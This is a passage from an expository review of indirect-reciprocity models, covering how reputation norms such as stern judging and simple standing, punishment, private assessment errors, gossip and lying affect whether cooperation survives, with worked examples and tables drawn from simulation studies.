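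Kawakatsu and colleagues conclude that this solves the scoring dilemma, but only in the sense that the population can resist these two kinds of newcomer. Its members may still cooperate very little. In the model, people who mean to help sometimes fail, but nobody helps by accident, so one slip between tit-for-tat neighbours eventually leads to permanent mutual refusal. If half of all games are local and errors are again 10%, the model's equations imply that 16% of members have good names and only about 7% of acts are helpful. The stability is also only local. Although newcomers earn less than their own neighbours, a member elsewhere could still gain by switching to unconditional cooperation.

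More forgiving strategies do much better and are a more promising way to rescue image scoring. If members help any neighbour who either cooperated last time or has a good public reputation, the same equations give about 65% cooperation. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that this strategy could also keep out both kinds of newcomer when errors were rare. At error rates of 20%, it could still do so if each member had two neighbours, but not if each had only one.

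### Punishing people with bad names

Members can also do more than refuse. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, let a donor pay α to reduce a bad recipient's payoff by β. They apply this to a setting in which a member's reputation is known with probability q and everybody treats unknown members as good. Without punishment, cooperation requires qb > c. With punishment, a bad name costs its owner β as well as b, so the requirement becomes

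q(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α.

Suppose that g = 1, that a punisher loses half as much as a donor loses by helping, and that the target of the punishment loses four times as much as the donor. Then q only has to exceed 0.17, instead of 0.50.

But punishment brings back a version of the original problem. Under every stable rule with punishment that Kim and Murase found, a member who only refuses to help someone with a bad name gets a bad name too. B would have to punish A at a loss, and if B only refused to help A, C would have to punish B.

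Whether punishment benefits the group depends on the kind of error. It helps when defectors tend to escape notice, because it makes up for the times they are not caught. But when observers assign wrong reputations or members fail to help by accident, punishment falls on many people who meant to cooperate, and payoffs can drop below what everybody would get if nobody ever helped.

Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, reach a more favourable conclusion, but they leave out errors of assessment. Members of their main type help others after receiving help, and otherwise help the good and punish the bad. Without punishment, this type can coexist with defectors, making up a share (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the population. This share equals 1 − g, so at g = 0.2 a fifth of the population defects. Punishment raises the share of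 cooperators, and it also raises average payoffs if it is effective enough and lowers the punisher's own payoff little enough. If the population starts with too few cooperators, everyone can still end up defecting.

The remaining defectors help keep this system stable, because unconditional cooperators earn bad names by helping them and become targets of punishment. Without defectors, unconditional cooperators would keep their good names and could spread until defectors were able to return.

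### Tolerated exploitation

Punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off, but stealing from a person with a bad name can be profitable. *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, by Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, describes such thefts on Yasawa Island in Fiji. When villagers persistently fail to contribute to communal work, gossip damages their reputations, and somebody may anonymously steal their crops. The thieves are often people who already had a grudge. The community would normally investigate a theft, but it ignores the theft if the victim has a bad name.

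In Bhui and colleagues' model of negative indirect reciprocity, members sometimes have a chance to steal, and sometimes a chance to improve their reputation by giving up something to benefit the group. Stealing from a good member gives the thief a bad name, but stealing from a bad one doesn't affect the thief's reputation. Nobody notices when a member declines to steal. Bad reputations therefore don't spread beyond the first offender, and members who steal from that offender gain by it.

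Reputation can prevent theft among good members if victims lose more than thieves gain. If opportunities to steal and to contribute are equally common, errors are rare and members meet at random, the difference must also exceed what a member gives up by contributing, or members who steal and never contribute will do better. Reputation can keep out members who contribute but steal from everyone only if a victim loses more than twice what the thief gains.

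The threat of theft makes people contribute, but it can also enforce customs that are useless or even harmful to the group. Giving bad names to people who fail to contribute also makes the system less stable. Persistent defectors already have bad names, so the extra penalty falls mainly on cooperators whom others wrongly believe to have shirked. Bhui and colleagues model such mistakes as random, but when people can rob anyone with a bad name, they also have a motive to give their neighbours bad names.

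## How one disagreement turns into many bad opinions

Under the leading eight norms, a discriminator who refuses to help a defector keeps a good reputation only if observers agree that the defector is bad. Under private assessment, two honest observers can hold different opinions of the same person, and may then disagree about anyone who deals with that person.

Models of private assessment record these opinions in an image matrix. The entry in row i and column j is i's opinion of j, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The entries in a column are all the same if assessment is public, but can differ if it is private.

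### A worked example

Take four discriminators, A, B, C and D, who start with good opinions of one another. They use stern judging, so they approve of those who help the good or refuse the bad, and condemn everyone else. All of them see every act, and only one of them makes a mistake:

1. B helps D, but A misreads this as a refusal and marks B as bad.
2. C helps B. B and D approve, but A thinks C has helped a bad person and marks C as bad.
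3. A meets B and refuses. A considers this justified, but B, C and D see a refusal to help somebody good, so they mark A as bad.

Each column below shows the whole matrix after one step. Each cell lists one member's opinions of A, B, C and D, in that order, with a dash in place of its opinion of itself. A disagreement is a pair of observers who hold different opinions of the same third person.

| Stern judging | 1. A misjudges B | 2. C helps B | 3. A refuses B |
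|---|---|---|---|
| A's opinions | – 0 1 1 | – 0 0 1 | – 0 0 1 |
| B's opinions | 1 – 1 1 | 1 – 1 1 | 0 – 1 1 |
| C's opinions | 1 1 – 1 | 1 1 – 1 | 0 1 – 1 |
| D's opinions | 1 1 1 – | 1 1 1 – | 0 1 1 – |
| Bad opinions | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Disagreements | 2 | 4 | 4 |

One misread act has led to five bad opinions out of a possible twelve, although nobody tried to cheat. The last step adds three bad opinions but no disagreements, because B, C and D all condemn A.

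Suppose D now meets A and refuses to help. B and C approve, but A marks D as bad. A now thinks badly of everybody else, and they all think badly of A. They can never be reconciled without another mistake. When B helps C, A sees one bad person helping another, and A will not help any of them.

The same three events do less damage under simple standing, which condemns only those who refuse somebody good:

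| Simple standing | 1. A misjudges B | 2. C helps B | 3. A refuses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's opinions | – 0 1 1 | – 0 1 1 | – 0 1 1 |
| B's opinions | 1 – 1 1 | 1 – 1 1 | 0 – 1 1 |
| C's opinions | 1 1 – 1 | 1 1 – 1 | 0 1 – 1 |
| D's opinions | 1 1 1 – | 1 1 1 – | 0 1 1 – |
| Bad opinions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Disagreements | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under simple standing, A approves of C at step 2, because helping always earns a good reputation. A still gets a bad reputation at step 3 but can repair it by helping C or D, and B can regain A's good opinion in the same way. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will disagree about the donor only if the donor refuses to help, whereas under stern judging they will disagree whatever the donor does.

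### When opinions become random

In *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, Uchida and Sasaki (2013) worked out where this process ends in a very large population. They proved that if observers ever make mistakes, or if some members miss some of the games, stern judging eventually leaves exactly half of all opinions good and half bad, so each opinion is no more informative than a coin toss.

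The reason is easiest to see when everybody observes every game. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen member, and μ the chance that an observer assigns the wrong reputation. Two observers of a donor disagree if they already disagreed about the recipient, unless exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens with probability m = 2μ(1 − μ). They also disagree if they agreed about the recipient and exactly one of them makes a mistake. The new chance of disagreement is therefore

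d(1 − m) + (1 − d)m = d + m(1 − 2d).

This is larger than d whenever d is below one half, so disagreement grows until it reaches one half.

Uchida and Sasaki say the result occurs because stern judging cannot repair a disagreement about a person. Their claim is slightly too strong, since B could have regained A's good opinion after step 1 by helping D. But each disagreement spreads to one other member on average before it disappears, and new mistakes keep creating more disagreements.

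When mistakes are rare, the collapse takes a long time. With μ = 1%, the formula implies that two observers disagree about 43% of members once each member has acted as a donor 50 times. This fits a simulation by Uchida and Sasaki with 100 players, a 1% error rate and 99% of members observing each game. In that simulation, opinions were still nearly unanimous after 50 games but completely disordered after 5,000. With μ = 0.1%, reaching the same level of disagreement would take about ten times as long, and the membership of many groups would have changed by then.

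Every member of this population is a discriminator, yet they end up helping each other at most half the time. If assessment were public and nobody made mistakes in judging, 95% of them would have good reputations even if 5% of attempts to help failed. Nobody here is defecting for gain, so the spread of bad opinions is a cause of the lost cooperation.

Two groups can have the same average reputation but very different levels of disagreement. Suppose that 60% of all opinions are good. If the good opinions are scattered at random, two observers agree about a third person only 52% of the time. If everyone sees the same 60% of members as good and the other 40% as bad, observers always agree. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, simulated 171 strategies and found that some kept agreement well above chance, even though each member judged alone. Observers agree more often if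 they approve of any donor who helps, whatever they think of the recipient, because they then disagree about that donor only if somebody misperceives the act.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, found a similar contrast. Under stern judging, about half the population thought well of any given member, whereas under simple standing and image scoring, nearly everyone thought well of some members and few thought well of others.

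### What happened to the leading eight

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all of the leading eight under private assessment. Onlookers had a 90% chance of seeing each act, and anyone who learned of an act mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time.

The researchers first kept everybody's strategy fixed. They simulated 90 players, of whom 30 followed one of the leading eight, 30 always helped and 30 always defected, and recorded what the rule's followers thought of everyone over a million interactions. They then let strategies spread by imitation in a population of 50, with a benefit five times the cost (g = 0.25) and rare random changes of strategy. The last column of the table gives the share of time players used the rule in these runs.

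| Rule | Followers considered good | Defectors considered good | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (L1) | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| Consistent standing (L2) | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| Simple standing (L3) | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Stern judging (L6) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Staying (L7) | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| Judging (L8) | 0% | 0% | 50%, without cooperation |

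With L3 to L6, the population consisted of defectors more than 99% of the time. Followers of judging survived, but they thought badly of everybody and so behaved exactly like defectors. Standing and staying went through the same kind of cycle as image scoring, in which unconditional cooperators replaced them and defectors then replaced the cooperators.

Only consistent standing competed successfully, but the population still rarely cooperated more than 65% of the time. The rule's followers often condemn each other. Even when they were the only players and saw every act, they cooperated less than 70% of the time once the error rate exceeded 5%. With q = 0.9 and 5% errors, they could keep out defectors at temptations below about 2 and unconditional cooperators at temptations above about 0.25. Between those limits, a variant that treated justified refusals as bad could invade.

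Schmid's thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), which includes this study, analyses how a population recovers from a single disagreement if nobody makes further mistakes. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, everybody eventually regains a good name. Under L4 and L7, this is almost certain in all but very small groups. Under stern judging and judging, the chance of full recovery is 1 − 1/N in a group of N. Otherwise, one member ends up permanently at odds with the rest, as with the four players above.

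Recovery time also differs. L1, L3, L4 and L7 take about N interactions, while L2 and L5 take on the order of N log N. Stern judging and judging take an average of N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) − N interactions, or about 175 in a group of 50. At the error and observation rates used in the simulations, members of such a group misperceive about two acts per interaction, so they never go long enough without new errors to recover.

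*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) traces the differences in recovery speed to how observers judge a good member who helps a bad one. Observers approve of the help under the four fastest rules but condemn it under the other four, which therefore punish a donor like C for helping someone whom only one observer considers bad.

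The players in these simulations form their opinions entirely alone. Real people also gossip, which can bring their opinions back into line.

### Condemned members and excused defectors

The table shows that observers can fail in two separate ways, by condemning members who mean to cooperate and by excusing members who never cooperate. Under consistent standing, observers condemn 43% of the norm's followers but excuse only 10% of defectors. Under simple standing, they condemn only 10% of followers but excuse 31% of defectors.

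How much this matters depends on temptation. Suppose that almost everybody is a discriminator, that discriminators think well of a share h of their own kind and a share f of defectors, and that both players decide whether to help in each meeting. A discriminator earns h(b − c) per meeting, and a defector earns fb. Since b/(b − c) = 1 + g, defecting pays less only if

h/f > 1 + g.

So when g = 1, discriminators must have good reputations more than twice as often as defectors, and when g = 4, more than five times as often. With h = 90% and f = 15%, defection isn't worthwhile until g reaches 5. If observers condemn more discriminators, so that h falls to 60%, that limit drops to 3. If h stays at 90% but observers excuse twice as many defectors, so that f rises to 30%, the limit drops to 2.

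Excusing defectors is therefore especially dangerous when temptation is high. Staying and simple standing make a useful comparison, because they condemn similar shares of their own followers. The opinions that Hilbe and colleagues recorded in the mixed group of 90 imply that followers of staying earn more than defectors up to a g of about 0.75. For simple standing the limit is only about 0.35. (Both limits are low because a third of this group helps everybody, including defectors.)

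The failure also gets worse as defectors become more common. Under simple standing, a defector gets a good name by refusing someone with a bad one. Let r be the share of the population that observers consider good, and e the chance that they assign the wrong reputation. According to the equations in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, the share of defectors considered good settles at

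er + (1 − e)(1 − r).

With e = 5%, this is 14% when 90% of the population has a good reputation, but 50% when half of it does. The figure is also 50% in a population made up almost entirely of defectors, so a few discriminators who tried to restart cooperation would waste help on half the defectors they met. This explains why populations in the simulations could not return to simple standing once defectors had taken over.

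Condemning cooperative members does harm at any level of temptation, because they lose help and others may think badly of them for refusing people they misjudge. When temptation is low, it also gives unconditional cooperators an advantage. They never refuse anyone on purpose, so they keep good reputations more easily than discriminators do (97% against 88% under standing). If help costs little, these better reputations are worth more than the help wasted on defectors. Unconditional cooperators spread and then defectors do, so a small gain from defecting does not necessarily make a population safe.

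Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about simple standing. They studied a very large population of discriminators who all observe every act but can each misjudge it independently. They tested whether a population using one assessment rule could resist a few newcomers using another, comparing 16 rules that use the donor's action and the recipient's reputation.

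Simple standing was the only rule that could resist all the others and maintain a high level of cooperation. When the error rate e is small, members cooperate about 1 − 2e of the time, or 98% with 1% errors. With 10% errors, simple standing was stable at g = 0.5, but followers of image scoring could invade when g was 10 or more, and members who approve of everybody could invade when g was about 0.05 or less. Shunning was stable in a narrow range, but its followers cooperated very little. Stern judging was never stable, because its followers thought equally well of each other and of defectors.

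Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference from the earlier study to what each study tested. They tested whether an established population could keep out a few newcomers. Hilbe and colleagues let chance replace whole populations, so cooperation also had to be able to return after defectors had taken over. Simple standing can keep out a few newcomers yet fail to restore cooperation after a takeover. This is a form of bistability, in which a group can identify defectors when they are few but begins to excuse them when they are many.

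### Replacing labels with scores

One remedy is to make a reputation less sensitive to any single act. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, let each observer keep a score for every other member, usually from −5 to 5. The score rises by one when the observer approves of the member's act and falls by one when they disapprove. Observers treat members with scores of zero or more as good. If A had scored B at 5 before misreading B's act, the score would have dropped to 4, A would still have seen B as good, and the dispute would not have started.

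With these scores, the time a population took to recover from a single disagreement was proportional to its size. A group of 50 using stern judging needed about 65 interactions, compared with 175 with simple labels. Standing, consistent standing and staying all kept cooperation above 80% even when observers misperceived 10% of acts. The paper's introduction reports cooperation well above 75% at this error rate for four rules, including judging, but its detailed results give a lower figure for judging, somewhere above 50%.

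L3 to L6 still lost to defectors because scores reduce the effect of mistakes but cannot correct a rule that rewards the wrong acts. Under all four rules, a bad member earns approval by refusing to help another bad member, so defectors can improve their scores without helping anyone. Schmid and colleagues call such rules "gullible".

Scores also give defectors more time. A defector who starts with a score of 5 can refuse six good people before everyone who saw the refusals considers the defector bad. Cooperating then earns a higher payoff than defecting from the start only if each member has more than 6(1 + g) meetings, instead of the 1 + g needed when one offence is enough to make someone bad. This raises the threshold from 2 meetings to 12 at g = 1, and from 5 to 30 at g = 4. The simulations largely leave out this drawback because they measure payoffs over very long periods.

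Lee and colleagues found a related limit in their model, where reputations vary continuously. If reputations respond only weakly to what members do, cooperation requires a higher ratio of benefit to cost, which means a lower temptation. Schmid and colleagues also found that scales of intermediate length worked best. But moving from two labels to three scores hurt consistent standing, which went from being in use 89% of the time to 46%.

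### Forgiving at random

Occasional forgiveness works well between two people who play tit-for-tat, because either can end a series of retaliations by helping anyway. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of this idea with the leading eight.

In the first, called assessment generosity, observers sometimes approve of an act that their rule condemns. Each observer decides separately whom to forgive, so forgiveness creates new disagreements. If D forgave A's refusal at step 3 of the example, D would think well of A while B and C did not, and they could then disagree about whoever met A next. Assessment generosity reduced cooperation under all eight rules.

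In the second kind of generosity, called action generosity, members sometimes help a person they consider bad. Everybody can see this help, so it causes less disagreement, and it sometimes raised cooperation slightly, but the leading eight still failed to spread. When temptation is high, both kinds of generosity also direct more help to defectors.

Generosity works better with a simpler assessment rule. In Schmid's "generous scoring", observers approve of anyone who helped last time and forgive a refusal with some fixed probability. They ignore the recipient's reputation, so two people who disagree about a recipient can still agree about the donor. If everyone uses generous scoring with the right probability of forgiveness, no individual can gain by switching to another strategy. This holds only if players have fairly accurate information about what others have done. Otherwise, they do better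 to rely on their own experience.

### Allowing for mistakes

Bayesian judgement also forgives, but according to the evidence. Instead of taking each act at face value, observers ask how likely it is that they misread it. Suppose that 10% of members are defectors, that everybody else always helps good recipients, and that observers misread 5% of acts. An observer who seems to see someone refuse a good recipient can use Bayes' rule to find the probability that the donor actually helped:

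(0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

The probability that someone who refused once is a cooperator would be 84% if only 1% of members were defectors, but 5% if half were. In the first case, it would make sense to wait for a second refusal before condemning anyone. Bayesian observers are therefore lenient in a cooperative group and become stricter as defection spreads.

Observers who reason about errors can also avoid some pointless condemnations. Under simple standing, for example, a donor who meets a bad recipient should be judged good whether they help or refuse. Ordinary observers still condemn some of these donors by mistake, but *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* notes that this cannot happen in models where observers reason about errors.

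The weakness of this method is that observers must know roughly how common defectors and mistakes are. If temptation rises suddenly, they may keep excusing refusals because their estimate is outdated. Observers with different estimates can also judge the same act differently, which brings back the original problem. In some of these models, even when observers reason about errors, reputations settle at a single predictable level only for certain parameter values.

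### When the environment changes too

So far, temptation has stayed fixed while opinions changed. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* combines reputation with an environment that changes along with the population. Assessment in its model falls between the public and private cases, because members of a group share their opinions but different groups may disagree. The assessment rule has two parameters, the probability that observers approve of helping a bad recipient and the probability that they approve of refusing to help one. Under stern judging, these are 0 and 1.

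These assessment equations do not include the costs and benefits of helping, so a change in the environment that affects only the payoffs leaves reputations as they are until members begin to act differently. Suppose discriminators have good names three times as often as defectors, which is enough to make defection unprofitable while g is below 2. If a shared resource runs low and the benefit of help falls from 2 times its cost to 1.4 times, g rises from 1 to 2.5. Defection is then profitable, even though observers are as accurate as before. Under simple standing, their accuracy later declines too, because each new defector is one more bad person for other defectors to refuse.

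## How gossip and lies carry a bad name

Gossip lets people compare their opinions of others. This can settle a disagreement before it leads to more disagreements, but gossip can also spread a false report to people who cannot check it.

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* defines gossip as a sender telling a receiver about a target who is absent or unaware of what the sender says. Suppose A tells B that C refused to help D. The report is accurate only if A judged C correctly, described that judgement truthfully and made it clear to B. B can then adopt A's opinion outright, average it with an earlier opinion of C, or weight it by what B thinks of A.

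Judging a report by its sender does not necessarily help. In *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation*, Traag, Van Dooren and De Leenheer (2013) simulated members who ask everyone else about C, then move their own opinion of C towards the opinions of people they like and away from those of people they dislike. These members usually lost to defectors when the benefit was less than about 20 times the cost (g above about 0.05). Members did much better if they talked to C about everybody else and liked C more when the two of them agreed, although the population could then split into two hostile factions.

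### How accuracy falls with each retelling

Suppose that an accurate report passes along a chain of people, and that each telling has a chance e of turning good into bad or bad into good. Two errors cancel out, so after n tellings the report is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2e)<sup>n</sup>.

| Tellings | Correct with 1% errors | Correct with 5% errors | Correct with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
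| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 80% | 66% |
| 10 | 91% | 67% | 55% |
| 20 | 83% | 56% | 51% |

A report that is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss, and the stronger the temptation to defect, the more accurate reports have to be. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) uses the condition 1 − 2μ > c/b, where μ is the chance that a member has the wrong reputation, c is what a helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If everybody relies on reports that have been passed on n times, with an error rate of e at each telling, this becomes (1 − 2e)<sup>n</sup> > g/(1 + g), where g measures the temptation to defect. With 5% errors, a report can go through 17 tellings at g = 0.2, six at g = 1 and two at g = 4.

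Errors that all go in one direction have different effects. If each telling has a 10% chance of turning good into bad and never does the reverse, then after ten tellings only 35% of reports about a cooperator are still good, but no defector gets a good report. If the errors go the other way, cooperators always get good reports, but so do defectors 65% of the time. The condition h/f > 1 + g from the previous section then fails once g exceeds about 0.54, and defecting becomes the better choice. Errors towards bad reports deter defection however strong the temptation, but they would make members refuse to help each other about two-thirds of the time.

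### How much gossip it takes to agree

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) worked out how much gossip a group needs in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*. In their model, everybody plays the donation game with everybody else, and each member privately judges every donor on one randomly chosen act. The members then gossip in rounds. In each round, every member asks a randomly chosen peer about each person in the group and adopts the peer's opinion. After the last round, they all observe new acts, and the cycle repeats.

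Two members are certain to agree about C once both have copied the same original observer, directly or through others. In a group of N, they ask the same peer with probability 1/N in each round, so about e<sup>−T/N</sup> of the disagreements remain after T rounds. Halving the disagreement takes about 69 rounds in a group of 100 and about 690 in a group of 1,000.

Copying does not make opinions more accurate. If 10% of observers misjudged C, each opinion still has a 10% chance of being wrong after any amount of honest copying. Copying helps when members next observe each other, because an observer who agrees with a donor about the recipient will recognise a justified refusal.

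With enough gossip, discriminators can resist a few defectors even under stern judging. The next table applies the paper's formula, assuming that 2% of attempts to help fail and that observers misjudge 2% of acts. The last column shows how often discriminators think well of each other at the point where they can only just resist defectors.

| g | Gossip needed (τ) | Rounds in a group of 100 | Good opinions among discriminators |
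|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 21 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 34 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 73 | 84% |

Resisting defectors does not guarantee much cooperation. According to the model's equations, discriminators in a group of 100 need about 100 rounds to think well of each other 90% of the time, whatever the temptation. The system is also bistable. At g = 0.25 and τ = 0.4, a population of defectors is just as stable as one of discriminators.

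The group could also rely on one well-known gossip. If members take each opinion from the same source with probability Q, disagreement is multiplied by 1 − Q². At g = 1, a Q of 54% reduces disagreement as much as the 34 rounds of conversation, without the errors that build up when a report is retold each round. After 34 rounds, a report with a 5% chance of error per telling is correct only 51% of the time, and one with a 1% chance is correct 75% of the time. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that random errors in transmission increase the amount of gossip needed, and that above some level of temptation no amount is enough. That level falls as errors become more common. The noisiest case they plot, applied to a group of 100, has an error rate of only 1.75% per telling.

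Under stern judging, bias towards good reports reduced the amount of gossip needed. When transmission was fairly noisy, a slight bias towards bad reports made cooperation harder to stabilise, but a strong one made it easier. If nearly everyone hears that someone is bad, they agree about that person, and stern judging approves when they refuse to help. The result concerns whether defectors can invade, not how often discriminators help each other. Under simple standing and shunning, a stronger bias towards bad reports always made defectors harder to keep out.

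### Choosing members by hearsay

In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, Giardini and Vilone (2016) studied gossip among people who use it to decide whom to let into their groups. Each group's permanent members fill the remaining places with outsiders they do not, on average, think badly of. Everyone in the group then chooses whether to contribute to a common pot. Members score one another, adding one when they see someone contribute and subtracting one when they see someone hold back. After each game, members exchange scores in pairs, and the listener averages the reported score with their own.

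Giardini and Vilone found that cooperation needed a lot of gossip. When half of the places were permanent, groups of four needed five stages of gossip for cooperators to win, with each member listening about 50 times per stage. Groups of 20 needed only two stages. Gossip also had to be combined with choice. When every place was permanent, groups of four lost all cooperation even with five stages of gossip.

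The type of error mattered more than the number of errors. Cooperation in groups of four survived even when listeners misheard almost half of the good reports as bad. It suffered more when they misheard bad reports as good, and most when both errors occurred. A group that wrongly rejects a cooperator can usually find another one, whereas a defector with a good reputation can exploit several groups.

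Part of this tolerance comes from the rules of the game. No one's score falls for turning a candidate away, so a false bad report harms its target but cannot set off the chain of refusals that occurs under image scoring. The temptation to defect is also very small. Each unit contributed returns 0.85 to every member of the group, so a contributor loses only 0.15 per unit. For one defector among contributors, g is about 0.06 in groups of four and 0.01 in groups of 20. Larger groups may need less gossip partly because their members have less to gain by defecting, relative to what cooperation brings.

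No one in this model lies deliberately. Cooperation declined when members gossiped only with people they thought well of, because they missed the useful information that defectors, too, passed on. Defectors would be less likely to share useful information if they could gain by lying.

### When members may lie

Számadó and colleagues let members differ in how they gossip as well as how they act. Honest members report what they believe. Some liars call everybody good, some call everybody bad, and some reverse every report. Members' behaviour and way of gossiping both spread to others according to their payoffs. At the start, 80% of the 100 members were honest and 80% were discriminators. Under image scoring and shunning, these discriminators punished bad recipients instead of merely refusing them.

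Cooperation nearly always collapsed. The researchers ran 1,700 simulations for each of four assessment rules, with benefits ranging from one to five times the cost. Cooperation was still above 5% after 10,000 generations in 96 runs with simple standing, 89 with shunning, two with image scoring and none with stern judging. Starting with 90% honest members and 90% discriminators made little difference.

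Liars who call everybody good or everybody bad convey nothing about the target, and those who reverse reports cancel out honest ones. The reliability of one telling, which was 1 − 2e before, is therefore the share of honest members minus the share who reverse reports. If 80% are honest and the rest are split equally among the three kinds of liar, reliability is 0.73. After five tellings it is 0.21, too low to support cooperation once g exceeds about 0.27. If all four types are equally common, reliability is zero. Cooperation in this model fails because reputations stop carrying information, and false praise contributes to that as much as slander does.

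The paper's abstract is too broad in describing the collapse as independent of the assessment rule and of costs and benefits. Both the rule and the benefit affected how long cooperation lasted, and the simulations did not cover temptations below 0.25. All the scenarios also allowed lying, so the paper relies on an earlier model for its comparison with honest gossip. This matters because Hilbe and colleagues showed that cooperation based on private opinions often collapses without any lies.

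A more important assumption is that lying brings the speaker neither gain nor loss. Számadó and colleagues introduce deception as something people do for advantage, but in their model honesty simply drifts at random, like any trait that does not affect payoffs. To see how much depends on this, let x be what a speaker gains by a lie, p the chance of exposure, F the future payoff lost if exposed, L the harm to the listener and s the weight that the speaker gives to the listener's interests. Lying pays if

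x > pF + sL.

In the model, lying neither harms nor benefits the liar. Even a small harm would favour honesty, and even a small benefit would favour lies, although chance could outweigh a very weak effect in a group of 100.

Cross-checking rumours raises p. Számadó and colleagues cite a model by Nakamaru and Kawata in which cooperators who met often could resist defectors who lied about their own records, because the cooperators could compare rumours with experience. They doubt that this works among strangers who meet at most once. The person who exposes a liar may also be lying, so listeners would need a way to check that person's claims too. In the laboratory study *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021), participants could ask for a second opinion, but this did not sustain cooperation.

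A penalty raises F. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out that gossip takes little effort but is risky, since the target may find out who was talking. It also analyses gossip by how far people's interests coincide, which s measures. A merchant who shares profits with the listener, for instance, would lose money by recommending a cheat. Számadó and colleagues accept that penalties and shared interests can keep communication honest, but argue that standard models of indirect reciprocity contain neither.

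*Explaining the evolution of gossip* argues that gossip does benefit the speaker, because it spreads reputations and so leads people to cooperate with those who gossip, and that gossipers therefore become more common. This explains why people gossip, but not why they do it truthfully. According to Stanford University (2024), cooperation thrived in the researchers' simulations only when the gossip was accurate. The review *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* still lists the honesty of gossip among the field's unsolved problems.

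### Pooling private judgements

Groups can also combine their members' opinions into one public reputation, and the method they use determines what happens when a minority makes a mistake. Suppose 2 out of 20 members wrongly think C is bad. If members copy each other at random until they all agree, everybody has a 10% chance of ending up with the mistaken view. If they average their opinions, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, everybody will rate C at 0.9. If they take a majority vote, everybody will rate C as good.

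Mun, Le and Baek (2024) proved in *Making public reputation out of private assessments* that repeated averaging brings everyone to the mean of the original opinions if every member's opinion carries the same total weight. This shrinks the minority's error but spreads it to everyone, and some assessment rules then magnify it. In their version of stern judging, reputations and help both vary between 0 and 1. If everyone rates everyone at 0.99 and helps to that degree, the next ratings are about 0.98, then 0.96, and so on towards 0.5. Under simple standing, the ratings slowly recover. Of the leading eight, only the four rules that approve when a good member helps a bad one kept cooperation stable.

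Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, studied voting by a panel of observers. The panel announces that a member is good if enough observers think so, and everybody acts on the announcement. The table shows how this would work if each observer independently misjudged 10% of people. The last column applies the condition h/f > 1 + g and ignores any effect of refusals on later reputations.

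| Who decides that someone is good | Cooperators declared bad | Defectors declared good | Defecting pays when g exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observer | 10% | 10% | 8 |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | about 115 |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% | almost no limit |
| At least one of five | 0.001% | 41% | 1.4 |

All four assessment rules that Radzvilavicius and colleagues tested supported high cooperation at g = 0.25 with the right panel. Strict panels worked best under stern judging and simple standing. Image scoring and shunning needed tolerant panels, probably because one meeting with a bad member can set off a series of refusals under these rules.

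Voting removes errors only if observers make them independently. If three of the five heard the same lie from the same person, the majority would condemn an innocent member, and the public announcement would make the lie look like a consensus. *Gossip Agents*, in which learning agents average their neighbours' opinions, also warns that a group can reach a wrong consensus.

### What high temptation adds

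When temptation is high, more people defect, so there is more true bad news to pass on. This can help the group by teaching discriminators whom to refuse. But defectors also have more reason to lie. Radzvilavicius and colleagues mention a donor who avoids helping by pretending to think badly of the recipient. If others believe the donor, the refusal looks justified.

Such a lie saves the donor c. Suppose that the liar does not care about the listener and loses one future benefit b if exposed. Then x = c and F = b, and the liar gains on average unless the chance of exposure is more than g/(1 + g). This is the same threshold as for recognising an ordinary defector, but a lie about a private opinion is probably harder to detect than a refusal.

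None of the studies that model or measure gossip here varies temptation and the gain from lying together:

| Study | Temptation | Does defection produce true bad reports? | Can speakers gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawakatsu and colleagues | varied | yes | no |
| Giardini and Vilone | very low, changes only with group size | yes | no |
| Számadó and colleagues | varied, from 0.25 upwards | yes | no |
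| Samu and Takács | fixed at 0.5 | yes | yes |

Samu and Takács paid participants for having a better reputation than their rivals, and participants spoke worse of those rivals. Making the payment ten times larger did not significantly increase this bias. So a greater gain from lying may not lead to many more lies, at least in a short experiment with students.

True bad news could also make lies more believable. A sensible listener, like the Bayesian observers described earlier, has less reason to doubt a bad report when defectors are common. A liar could exploit that trust to slander one of the remaining cooperators. The gossip models above do not include this effect, because their listeners do not take into account how likely a report is to be true.

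## How one member's bad name attaches to a whole group
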